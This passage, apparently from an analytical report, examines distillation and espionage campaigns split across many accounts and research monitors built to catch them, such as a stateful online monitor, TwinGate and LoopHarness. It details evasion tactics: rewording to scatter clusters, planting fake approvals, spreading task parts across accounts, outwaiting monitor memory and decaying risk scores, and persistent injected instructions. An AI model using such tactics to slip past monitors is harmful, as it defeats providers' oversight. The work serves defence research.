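| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 | 857 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai), June | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28 million | 45 | 25 |
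| Xiaomi, March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 | 6 |

Most of the counts are rounded, and the averages assume that every account was active for the whole period. Even so, the averages differ widely. A daily limit of 500 requests per account would have caught Alibaba's accounts at their peak, but every other average in the table falls below it. Catching Moonshot's accounts would require a limit of about five requests a day, which a coding agent can exceed on one ordinary task. Javed and Paxson faced the same problem with machines that each guessed only a few passwords.

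The two counts for Alibaba also show how uncertain a first estimate can be, since the June figure covered only a fraction of what Anthropic eventually attributed to Alibaba. If the June figure was complete, at least 123 million of the later total came after 5 June, and the daily volume more than tripled. Otherwise, Anthropic had missed part of the earlier traffic and found it afterwards.

Banning accounts had a limited effect. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious proxy accounts before it acts, so that it can act against the whole operation. However, the accounts may keep collecting answers while it investigates.

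Outside observers had also doubted that access controls would be enough. According to ASIS International, a US House committee found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies and resellers after American labs tightened their rules. Uren (2026) expressed similar doubt in the title *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

### Requests that really were innocent

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. The customers didn't know that Claude was involved, and many of their requests were presumably ordinary work.

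No monitor could use the customer's words to identify such a request as part of a distillation campaign, because an honest user of Claude could write the same words. The two requests differ in what happens to the answer, so Anthropic has to detect the campaign from the accounts, the payments and the route the request took. This is a practical exception to Azarafrooz's argument for monitoring prompts, because the customer who wrote the prompt did not share the lab's goal.

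Other requests were easier to recognise because Alibaba added the same instruction to each one. The instruction made Claude write out its reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Repeated text like this can link accounts that have nothing else in common. DeepSeek and Moonshot used a new session to recover reasoning that Claude had withheld in an earlier one, so checking either session alone could miss the connection.

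A lab can also avoid having accounts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a proxy service, which let it collect exchanges from people who used the service for their own purposes. Even perfect account linking would lead only to the customers and resellers behind SenseTime's transcripts, not to SenseTime.

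Zhipu split one project between two American companies' models. It used one to solve cybersecurity problems and the other, Claude, mainly to grade the answers. Each company had records of only its part of the project, so neither could reconstruct the whole without information from the other.

### Making each exchange worth less

In February, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to look for signs of distillation and tools to look for coordinated activity across many accounts. It said it was also sharing technical indicators with other companies and checking some types of account more strictly.

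Later measures relied less on finding the accounts. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. With the Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make the model reveal its reasoning. These measures apply whether or not Anthropic has linked an account to a campaign, so splitting the work among more accounts doesn't get around them.

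EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports early results from Anthropic's October update. The safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest. If that reduction holds for each request, a lab would need 10 to 100 times as many requests to collect the same amount, which would be expensive and easier to notice. But Anthropic can measure the reduction only for extraction it recognises.

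The classifiers can also inconvenience honest users. According to the same update, they could block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, which could still mean up to 100,000 mistakes in 100 million harmless requests. Anthropic warns on a help page that some developers may have to adjust their software, especially if it rewrites earlier turns to shorten a long conversation.

### The accusations and the replies

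Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House accused foreign actors of running large distillation campaigns. China's embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

In July, American officials threatened sanctions after Moonshot released its new model Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts or the payment methods. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers also thought the claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

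Account records can support the claim that a lab collected millions of answers, but they can't show how much those answers contributed to its model's ability. Most of that ability could still have come from the lab's own research. EconoTimes similarly notes that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI industry as a whole.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made further accusations against six companies, including the three from Anthropic's February disclosure. They said the activity had gone on since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the agencies' advisory listed the American models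 each company had targeted. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

### How much harm came before detection

In both cases, a person or company divided the work, and most requests revealed little on their own. Investigators found the connection by comparing many requests. The same delay in detection has different consequences for espionage and for distillation.

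A spy may need only one successful intrusion, and by the time Anthropic had mapped the GTG-1002 campaign, the group had entered several organisations and taken data. Anthropic also reported that the group apparently handed continuing access to other teams. Banning the group's Claude accounts would not have removed that access, so the affected organisations had to find and close it themselves.

Harm from distillation grows more gradually, because a single answer does little for a lab, which needs many. If a provider stops a campaign halfway, the lab gets only about half the data it planned to collect. Anthropic caught MiniMax relatively early, before the company released the model it was training.

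Even early detection may have come too late to prevent most of the benefit. Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude's answers in three versions of its Qwen model. The lab already had enough data to train on by the time investigators could name it.

An alarm threshold that suits one kind of harm can therefore be badly wrong for another. An operator concerned about distillation may reasonably wait for ten thousand similar requests before raising an alarm. For an intrusion, the operator would want an alarm after a few related steps, and would have to accept more false alarms.

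### Campaigns that nobody has reported

The public learns about a split campaign only if someone detects it and decides to disclose it. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel activity it found, rather than typical misuse. They can illustrate how attackers work, but they are not a random sample of attacks.

They also can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed. A company that found ten campaigns would have a detection rate of 100% if it missed none and 10% if it missed ninety, but the published record would be the same either way.

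In September 2026, the US agencies named six companies and Anthropic named seven, with five on both lists. This overlap is not a reliable guide to how many cases both missed. A small overlap between independent lists can suggest that many cases are on neither, but these lists are not independent, because Anthropic shares its indicators with the authorities. Both are also more likely to include the largest campaigns, which increases the overlap and makes the number of missed cases look smaller than it is.

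The selection also affects which signals seem useful. Shared payment methods appear in the evidence because some attackers used the same payment method for several accounts. Attackers who paid for every account separately, or ran a model on their own computers, are less likely to appear in any report. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she found it odd that a state-sponsored group would use Claude when it could build something in-house, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. If she is right, its behaviour is a poor guide to how a group that wants to stay hidden would act.

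High volume helped expose both kinds of campaign. The distillers needed millions of answers, and the espionage group worked faster than any human team could. An attacker who needed only a few dozen answers and could wait weeks between them would show neither that volume nor that speed, and these cases provide no evidence about whether Anthropic would notice.

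## Linking requests from different accounts

Anthropic linked accounts in its distillation cases partly through payments and network infrastructure. An attacker who leaves no such traces still has to tell the model what to do, so a monitor can group requests by their content instead. To detect port scans, SPICE similarly looked for related packets regardless of their source.

Two research systems from 2026 link requests to language models from different accounts. TwinGate, published in April, blocks a request if it seems to serve the same harmful purpose as an earlier one. An online stateful monitor, published in May, adds up suspicion across similar requests from any account.

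### Adding up suspicion by subject

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed for a company whose agents serve tens of thousands of users. The researchers assumed that an attacker can open any number of accounts, so the monitor compares each new request with earlier requests from all users.

The monitor first uses a language model to read the request and the conversation so far and give a suspicion score between 0 and 1, as a standard monitor does. An embedding model then turns the same text into a vector that represents its meaning. The monitor compares this vector with the centres of its clusters, which are groups of earlier requests with similar vectors. If no centre is close enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise, it joins the cluster with the closest centre, and that centre moves slightly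 towards the new vector.

The monitor keeps a list of suspicious requests for each cluster, sorted by score and without duplicates. It adds up only the highest few scores. If their sum passes a threshold, and enough of them are above a minimum, the monitor calls a second model. It also calls the second model when the current request looks very suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright. The second model reads the current request together with the strongest evidence from the cluster and decides whether to allow the request.

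Suppose the monitor adds up the top three scores, each of which must be at least 0.4, and the threshold for the sum is 1.5. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. A standard monitor that refuses requests at 0.8 would allow all three. Their sum is 1.65, so the next request in that cluster goes to the second model, even if it comes from a fourth account and looks harmless. That account may well belong to an honest user interested in the same subject, which is why the sum only triggers a review.

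The clusters also make the monitor fast enough for live traffic. If a million earlier conversations fall into 2,000 clusters, the monitor makes 2,000 comparisons for a new request instead of a million. Brown and colleagues report negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic, while the rest has to wait for the second model.

### What pooling added in the tests

Brown and colleagues built a distributed attack that a standard monitor caught only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. For the main experiment, they mixed 50 such attacks on hacking exercises into a stream of harmless records from coding and web agents, and repeated this five times with new harmless records. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The standard and stateful monitors both used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge.

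| Harmless traffic, compared with attack traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times as much | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times as much | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times as much | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times as much | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times as much | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

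The stateful monitor did better than the standard monitor at every setting in the table. When both monitors had a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the stateful one caught about five more of the 50 attacks.

That rate is still high. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, 1.47% means about 400 harmless conversations contain a refusal. Even if the monitor also refused something in every harmful conversation, about 60% of the interrupted conversations would be harmless. Attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred on a real service. At that rate, a company with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them.

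Professional security testers might have more trouble than this average suggests, because the harmless traffic was mostly general programming and web tasks. The instructions to the second model also include a warning that the test policy may block legitimate defensive work.

Brown and colleagues also say the stateful monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, their measure of detection time was 37.2 harmful steps for the standard monitor and 25.4 for the stateful one. The measure appears to be the 99th percentile, and an attack that the monitor missed counts at its full length. The standard monitor missed 32% of attacks at that setting and the stateful one missed 15%, so the figures probably depend heavily on how long the missed attacks were. They are weak evidence of how quickly either monitor stops the attacks it catches.

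### Why pooling gathers noise too

In the earlier example, a harmful task has ten steps that score 0.2 each. If an agent runs each step from a different account, a monitor that groups by account gets no total above 0.2. A monitor that groups by content gets a total of 2.0 if all ten steps land in one cluster.

But the cluster also collects harmless requests on the same subject. Suppose these score 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, because most score zero and a few look fairly suspicious. If the scores are independent, a hundred of these requests add about 2 to the total, with a standard deviation of 1. That standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of harmless requests, while the attack still adds only 2.0.

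| Harmless requests in the cluster | Their average total | Chance variation (one standard deviation) | Attack's 2.0 as a multiple of that variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 10 | 0.2 |

An operator can subtract the average amount that harmless requests add to the total, but random variation around that average remains. An attack mixed with 100 harmless requests makes the total unusually high, whereas with 10,000, chance alone often produces a rise of the same size.

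The online monitor avoids the worst of this because it adds up only the highest scores, so thousands of requests that score zero have no effect. But a larger cluster contains more harmless requests that happen to score high. If one harmless request in 1,000 scores above 0.6, a cluster of 100 will usually have none, while a cluster of 10,000 will have about ten. Those ten could trigger a review by themselves and push the attack's weaker evidence off the list that the second model reads. Smaller clusters would contain fewer of these requests but would be more likely to separate the parts of an attack.

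The test results fit this explanation. With ten times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor caught 87.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 3.09%. With 100 times as much, it caught 85.0% at 4.30%. Brown and colleagues say the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. A standard monitor judges each conversation separately, so extra traffic doesn't worsen its scores. The published percentages don't show how fast the advantage narrows, because they compare the monitors at a different false-positive rate in each stream.

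Real users aren't independent of one another either, which makes the problem harder than in the example. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) used logs of real ChatGPT conversations to study whether a provider could detect distillation from the text of requests alone. Students with the same homework send similar questions, and companies run the same scripts from several accounts. A monitor can therefore detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week.

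Khilar's best-performing detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks not used to design them, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. But the attacker controlled at least 14% of the accounts in these tests, a far larger share than any real campaign is likely to have. When Khilar lowered the share from 20% to 0.5% in a separate test, one detector went from catching every campaign to catching none. It failed because it no longer picked out the attacker's accounts, which would still have scored high enough to raise an alarm if the detector had examined them as a group.

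### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Brown and colleagues had six red-teamers (people who attack a system to help improve it) test successive versions of their monitor over two months. The red-teamers could see the monitor's scores and cluster assignments, open new sessions and clear its memory. They made more than 100,000 attacks over 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user identities.

The exercise showed that changes in wording could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory for too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to collect evidence from a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. To reduce the false alarms, they removed duplicates and ranked the evidence by score, so that the second model reads only the strongest.

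Some red-teamers tried to mislead the second model by planting false evidence, such as fake approvals. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within a single conversation. For the other attacks, which were distributed attacks and ordinary jailbreaks, the paper shows how the flagging rate changed with the amount of earlier activity but gives no overall rate.

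The monitor flagged both kinds more often as related activity built up in other sessions. The result for jailbreaks surprised the researchers, because a jailbreak doesn't need to be split. But people looking for a jailbreak that works try many similar versions, often from different accounts. More activity in the same conversation also helped at first, but made little difference beyond about 8,000 tokens.

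The monitor's performance in practice is hard to predict from these results. The red-teamers knew much more about the monitor than an ordinary attacker would, which made their attacks stronger. But they worked in isolated copies of its memory that presumably contained little ordinary traffic, so the monitor had less noise to filter out. Brown and colleagues say the monitor does not solve the problem. An attacker who works hard to disguise the parts of a task, or who has a strong jailbreak, can still hide evidence and complete some of the work.

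### TwinGate's two encoders

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider has no trustworthy information about users' identities. Requests from all users arrive in one mixed stream, and the defence can use only the text of the requests.

Similar wording is a poor guide to which requests belong together, because the parts of one task can be about quite different subjects. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang et al., 2026) gives the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary embedding model may place these questions far apart, although they serve the same project.

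TwinGate uses two embedding models, or encoders. Its developers trained one to place requests with the same harmful goal close together, even when their subjects differ. The other, which they left unchanged and call the frozen encoder, measures whether two requests mean nearly the same thing.

To train the first encoder, they gave it batches that mixed harmless requests with the parts of several harmful tasks. For each harmful request *i* and each partner *p* that belongs to the same task, training reduces the quantity

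−log [ exp(similarity of *i* and *p* / τ) / sum over all other requests *j* of exp(similarity of *i* and *j* / τ) ],

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the encoder separates requests. Suppose *i* has one partner and three unrelated requests in its batch. If all four are equally similar to *i*, the fraction is 1/4 and the quantity is 1.39. As the partner moves closer and the others move away, the fraction approaches 1 and the quantity approaches zero.

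The developers never use a harmless request as *i* in this formula, so training pushes harmful requests away from harmless ones but does not pull harmless requests towards each other. Performance collapsed in a version that clustered harmless tasks in the same way as harmful ones. In training, but not in the tests, the developers also included each harmful goal in its complete form, which gave its scattered parts a common point to move towards.

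When a new request arrives, TwinGate first uses the frozen encoder to look for an earlier request with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, it repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses the trained encoder to find the earlier request closest in purpose, and blocks the new one if the similarity passes a threshold.

TwinGate needs the frozen encoder because different people often ask the same harmless question. If two users ask how to convert a file to PDF, the trained encoder gives both questions almost the same vector. With that encoder alone, TwinGate would treat the second question as another part of the first user's task and block it. The frozen encoder detects the repeat, so the second user gets the same permission as the first.

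TwinGate stores earlier requests and decisions but doesn't keep a running risk total. A single close match is enough for it to block a request. The first part of an attack always gets through because it has nothing to match. Requiring two matches instead of one reduced recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%. With one match required, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker had already received between one and two answers on average.

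### How TwinGate performed

Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million requests. It contains 603,842 separate harmless requests, plus 250,625 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones that were divided into parts. The same three language models divided both kinds of task, so that the encoder couldn't tell them apart by writing style. Sun and colleagues kept an attack only if its parts passed individually and together gave a harmful, usable answer. They reserved a tenth of the data for testing, and no task appeared in both the training and test data.

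TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. At similar recall, a monitor based on the one by Yueh-Han and colleagues flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. But their original monitor was designed to follow a single conversation, and when a stream mixes requests from many users, most of the requests in a monitor's window come from other users.

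On a server with four GPUs, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests per second. It took less than 300 milliseconds for 99% of them, and it can run while the main model processes the request. At 1,700 requests per second, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.2% would wrongly block about three requests every second.

The developers then tested attackers who adapt. An automated attack succeeded 99% of the time against an undefended model and 9% of the time against one protected by TwinGate. Rewording each part raised the latter rate to 16%. An attacker who used a full copy of the trained encoder to make new requests look unlike earlier ones succeeded 18% of the time. Further attempts did not raise any of these rates much. Attacks that mixed harmful requests with harmless text succeeded at most 10% of the time, and attempts to make TwinGate block honest users left its false-positive rate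 at about 0.2%.

The 9% is lower than in the main results, where TwinGate missed up to 24% of harmful tasks. Sun and colleagues explain that TwinGate stored the automated attacker's many failed attempts, which gave it more examples to match. An attack that needed only a few attempts would leave fewer examples, so TwinGate might miss more than 9% of such attacks.

They also calculated how many parts of one task could avoid matching each other. If *r* is the smallest angle that must separate two vectors to avoid a match, *R* is the radius of the region that the task occupies, and *d* is the number of dimensions of that region, then

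largest number of parts ≤ (2*R* / *r*)^*d*.

Training reduces *R*, which lowers the limit. But even if *R* equals *r* and there are only ten dimensions, the limit is 1,024 parts, far more than most attacks need. The experiments are therefore better evidence of TwinGate's strength than this formula is.

### How long TwinGate can remember

Like the network monitors, TwinGate has limited memory. One 40-gigabyte GPU can hold about 6 million earlier requests. At 1,000 requests per second, the rate in one of the developers' tests, that space would fill in about 100 minutes. An attacker could wait longer than that between the parts of a harmful task.

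Sun and colleagues make the memory last longer by merging similar stored requests and discarding the entries that have gone longest without a match. They tested this on streams in which the parts of each attack were as far apart as possible. Performance stayed close to that of an unlimited memory when the system could keep 25% as many entries as there were requests. It declined noticeably at 15% and badly at 10%.

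At 1,000 requests per second, a system receives about 2.6 billion requests a month. Storing even a quarter of them would fill more than 100 such GPUs for each of TwinGate's two databases. The developers point out that larger and cheaper storage is available, but they also say that keeping every request indefinitely would be impractical and would conflict with users' privacy.

### Why the two sets of results can't be compared

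TwinGate's false-positive rate looks about seven times lower than the online monitor's 1.47%, and its recall looks higher. The two papers measured different things:

| | Online stateful monitor | TwinGate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Agents attempting hacking exercises | Harmful questions divided into smaller ones |
| Harmless traffic | Records of coding and web agents | Public collections of questions and instructions |
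| False positives counted per | Conversation | Request |
| Recall and false-positive rate | 65.8% at 1.47%, with 100 times as much harmless traffic | Over 76% at under 0.2% |

The difference in counting alone could explain the gap in false positives. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.2% per request would interrupt 1.47% of conversations with seven or eight requests, and agents often make many more requests than that. But errors are probably concentrated among users who work on sensitive subjects, so the average user would have fewer interruptions and some users would have many more.

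Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later ran the same test on versions of both systems in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Bowen Sun, the paper's lead author, is also the lead author of *TwinGate*. The attacks came from 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked to do the whole task. Each task requires several pieces of code, and the researchers created 11,393 harmless requests for exactly those pieces. They allowed a monitor to refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Within those limits, neither system blocked any attacks.

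The original systems may still be useful despite this result. The version of the online monitor tested used a very small language model as its judge and showed it only the beginning of each request. TwinGate's encoders at first read less than 5% of a typical request, although correcting this did not change the outcome. The harmless requests were also as hard as possible to distinguish from the attacks, because they asked for the same things.

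### When honest users ask for the same things

That difficulty is the main limit on any defence that groups requests by content. Three accounts that each ask for one piece of code may belong to three unrelated programmers, or to one attacker who will put the pieces together. The text can be the same in both cases, with only the use of the answers differing, as with the customer questions that Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded.

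Sun, Zhao and colleagues measured the drawback of linking accounts by testing a monitor that was told exactly which piece of code each request would supply. When it kept a separate record for each account, it refused no harmless requests but stopped none of the attacks that used a new account for every request. When it kept one record for all accounts, it stopped all of these attacks but refused about 22% of the harmless requests for the same pieces, because it added up pieces that different people had requested for unrelated reasons.

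Requests that look alike but have different purposes also make linking harder. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find earlier requests with the same purpose, and tested it by hiding parts of divided tasks among 50,000 real user requests. The closest match came from the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 91.0% when they added the parts of 24 other tasks, and to 77.2% when they added requests that resembled the hidden parts but had a different purpose. The amount of unrelated traffic mattered less than the number of similar requests. In the test that combined both kinds of interference, the five models they compared found the right task for only 51% to 62% of the harmful requests.

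Liao and colleagues present their method as a way to select cases for further review, not as a complete defence. A provider using it would have to store and search sensitive conversations from many users, and might refuse an innocent person's question because the system had combined it with a stranger's.

Khilar found similar confusion between distillers and honest customers. When a few accounts worked through a standard set of mathematics questions, as a company might to evaluate a model, the detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. It raised alarms just as often for real distillation campaigns in the same tests.

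The content of requests was much more useful when Khilar had other evidence to start from. Given 30% of the accounts in a campaign, the method used their requests to find 96% to 100% of all the accounts involved. A real investigation would probably do worse, because the test used thresholds chosen with hindsight and assumed that the provider knew how many accounts to look for. But the result suggests that investigators could identify the first accounts from payment records or network addresses, then look for the rest by comparing requests.

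## What happens when a risk score fades with time

TwinGate discards old requests when its memory fills up. Designers also make risk totals fade on purpose, as in *FinHarness*, so that one odd request doesn't count against an honest user forever. This may be reasonable in a conversation with a person, but it is riskier with an agent that works unattended for days, because the agent's ordinary work can supply enough steps that raise no suspicion for an earlier warning to fade.

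Such agents run in a loop. A person sets one goal, and the agent looks for work, plans it, carries it out with tools, checks the result and saves some notes, then starts again. Each pass, called an iteration, normally has its own trajectory. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in June 2026 that this outer loop was becoming "ever more present" in software work, although he had not had much success with it for code he cared about.

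LoopHarness, a safety system from August 2026, is designed for these agents. Its developers point out that widely used safeguards judge one trajectory at a time and carry no record over to the next. The developers prove two results about the consequences of this and propose a risk total that stops fading after a serious violation.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose an attack gets past the safeguards in 5% of iterations, and the iterations are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* iterations is then

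1 − 0.95^*n*.

The probability that the attack succeeds at least once is 48.7% after 13 iterations, 51.2% after 14 and 99.4% after 100. The safeguards work as well in the last iteration as in the first, but a longer run gives the attack more chances to succeed.

LoopHarness's developers need a slightly weaker condition than independence. The chance of failure must be at least 5% in every iteration, whatever happened before, and the loop must keep running without a halt or a limit on its actions. Even this condition may not hold, because the model probably resists an attack that has already failed many times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts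 had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

On a much smaller open model, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that repeated attempts were close to independent, with results varying only 1.24 times as much as independence would predict. So the simple formula may be roughly right for one model and far too pessimistic for another.

Assuming a constant attack success rate per iteration overestimated the risk in LoopHarness's own test. Against an agent whose safeguards reset after each iteration, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of five-iteration runs and 6.2% of ten-iteration runs. At the rate from the first five iterations, they would have succeeded in about 11% of twenty-iteration runs. The measured rate was still 6.2%, and every success in those runs came in the third or eighth iteration.

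Even when nobody is trying to mislead them, agents on long runs can break a safety rule they received many turns earlier. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* and found it at a rate of 11.5% with GPT-5.5. One possible cause is that agents compress their history to save space. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, compression can erase a safety rule because the rule seems irrelevant until the agent breaks it.

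Shen and colleagues also give a more general condition for eventual failure. Let *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on be lower bounds on the chance of a violation at each step, given that none has happened yet. If the sum of these bounds grows without limit, a violation is almost certain eventually, even if the chance per step shrinks. For example, the sum grows without limit if the chance is 5% at the first step, 2.5% at the second, 1.67% at the third and so on, but the total chance of a violation reaches one half only after more than 500,000 steps. If the chance instead starts at 5% and halves at every step, the sum stays below 10%, and most runs never fail.

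### When a more capable monitor cannot help

LoopHarness's first formal result applies to any monitor that starts fresh in each iteration. The result holds if the monitor's decision depends only on what it can read in the current iteration, and if everything the monitor can read over the whole run has the same probability distribution under attack as in harmless work.

Recall therefore equals the false-positive rate. An alarm depends only on what the monitor reads, so if the same material appears equally often in attacks and harmless runs, alarms do too. A monitor that catches 90% of these attacks also flags 90% of harmless runs. Using a more capable model or randomizing some of its decisions can't improve on this.

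The second premise has to cover the whole run, because single iterations can look normal when their combination doesn't. Suppose the agent saves a code, A or B, in each of two iterations. The codes match in harmless runs and differ in attacks. In any one iteration A and B are equally likely, so a single iteration can't be used to tell which kind of run it belongs to. But a monitor with no memory that raises an alarm at every B will flag all the attacks and only half of the harmless runs, because every attack contains one B. A monitor that remembers the first code and compares it with the second will make no mistakes.

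If the combinations also have the same distribution, remembering the same material doesn't help. The monitor needs other evidence, such as a record that the operator rejected this task earlier or that someone altered a saved file after the agent wrote it. If that evidence is present in every attack and absent from all harmless work, a monitor that uses it can separate the two without error. This half of the result is close to true by definition. It also guarantees only detection, and the alarm may come after the harmful action.

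Attacks rarely look exactly like harmless work, so the result is best read as a limit. The gap between recall and the false-positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the distance is 0.05, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% can have a recall of at most 6%. The divided programming tasks that defeated both TwinGate and the online monitor were close to indistinguishable from harmless work, since honest users and the attacker asked for the same pieces of code.

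Completing the user's task doesn't show that a session was safe either. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested attacks in which a file from one session influences a later one. The attacks succeeded in 64.7% of 1,890 runs. In 53.0% of the runs, the agent completed the user's task and also achieved the attacker's goal, so a check on whether the task was completed would have passed those runs.

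*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that collects the extra evidence outside the agents. It records which sensitive values appeared earlier, which agent handled them and where the current action will send data. It treats these records as evidence, but not an agent's own explanation. However, it keeps the records only for the length of a session, so it doesn't combine evidence across sessions.

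### How long a warning lasts

The second formal result concerns a monitor that carries its risk total from one iteration to the next but lets it fade. As in *FinHarness*, the total after each iteration is the larger of the new score and *γ* times the old total, where *γ* is a decay factor between 0 and 1. The system blocks certain risky actions while the total is at or above a threshold *θ*.

Suppose an iteration produces evidence of size *ρ*, at least as large as the threshold, and nothing suspicious follows. After *k* quiet iterations, the total is *ρ* × *γ*^*k*. The block ends at the first whole number *k* greater than

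log(*ρ* / *θ*) / log(1 / *γ*).

In the developers' example, the evidence is 0.8, the decay factor 0.7 and the threshold 0.5. The total falls to 0.560 after one quiet iteration, which is still high enough to block the action, but after two it is 0.392, which is too low. Evidence below about 0.71 (0.5/0.7) is under the threshold after one quiet iteration, so carrying the total over has no benefit.

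The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. A block that lasts one iteration covers a large part of a three-iteration job and almost none of a job with a thousand. The designer can choose slower decay, but only postpones the end of the block:

| Decay factor | Quiet iterations until the block ends | Later iterations without a block, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 999 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 996 |
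| 0.99 | 47 | 954 |
| 0.999 | 470 | 531 |

To keep this warning in force for all 1,000 iterations, the designer would need a decay factor of about 0.9995, which is almost no decay. A false alarm of the same size would then last just as long. Fixed time windows in scan detection also lose old evidence, but all at once rather than gradually.

Letting a risk score fade makes sense if old evidence is a weaker sign of present danger than new evidence. That is often true of a person's odd request, but not of something an attacker has planted. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) tested hidden instructions that stayed in an agent's files after the attacker had gone, resetting the chat history before each of five later sessions. In one of its two kinds of attack, the instructions took effect in each session in 8.3% of trials with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% to 22.2% of trials with a Claude model. The rates did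 not steadily decline, because the file was the same each time. A risk score that shrank by 30% per session would have wrongly suggested that the danger was passing.

### The latch and the rest of LoopHarness

LoopHarness combines decay with a latch. Once an iteration contains one of about twenty defined violations, the latch stops the risk total from falling for the rest of the run. These violations include forged information about a task's origin, tampering with the agent's memory, and a rejected task that returns without new approval. The latch doesn't engage if the second model that checks the agent's work is unavailable or returns only a request for review, because the designers didn't want a missing or inconclusive check to lock the system.

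Unlike *FinHarness*, LoopHarness keeps its total across all iterations of a run and saves it so that a crash doesn't erase it. The total still starts at zero in each new run, so it doesn't include risk from earlier runs.

Four other components supply evidence to the total or act on it:

- An intake check examines each new task's source, approval and relevance to the original goal, and looks for tasks that the system has rejected before.
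- A memory check uses cryptographic codes to detect changes to saved notes. The system can restore an earlier version of the notes, but doing so never lowers its safety counters.
- A checker, which runs on a different model from the agent, compares the agent's account of its work with what the tools recorded.
- A governor takes away the agent's permissions in stages as the total rises, down to read-only access, and stops the run if it uses up a fixed budget.

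Fixed rules classify irreversible actions as authorised or unauthorised after the agent has taken them, and the unauthorised ones count towards the budget. Let *B* be the budget and *m* the largest number of irreversible actions the agent can take between one check and the next. The governor stops the run once the count reaches *B*, so the final count is at most *B* + *m* − 1.

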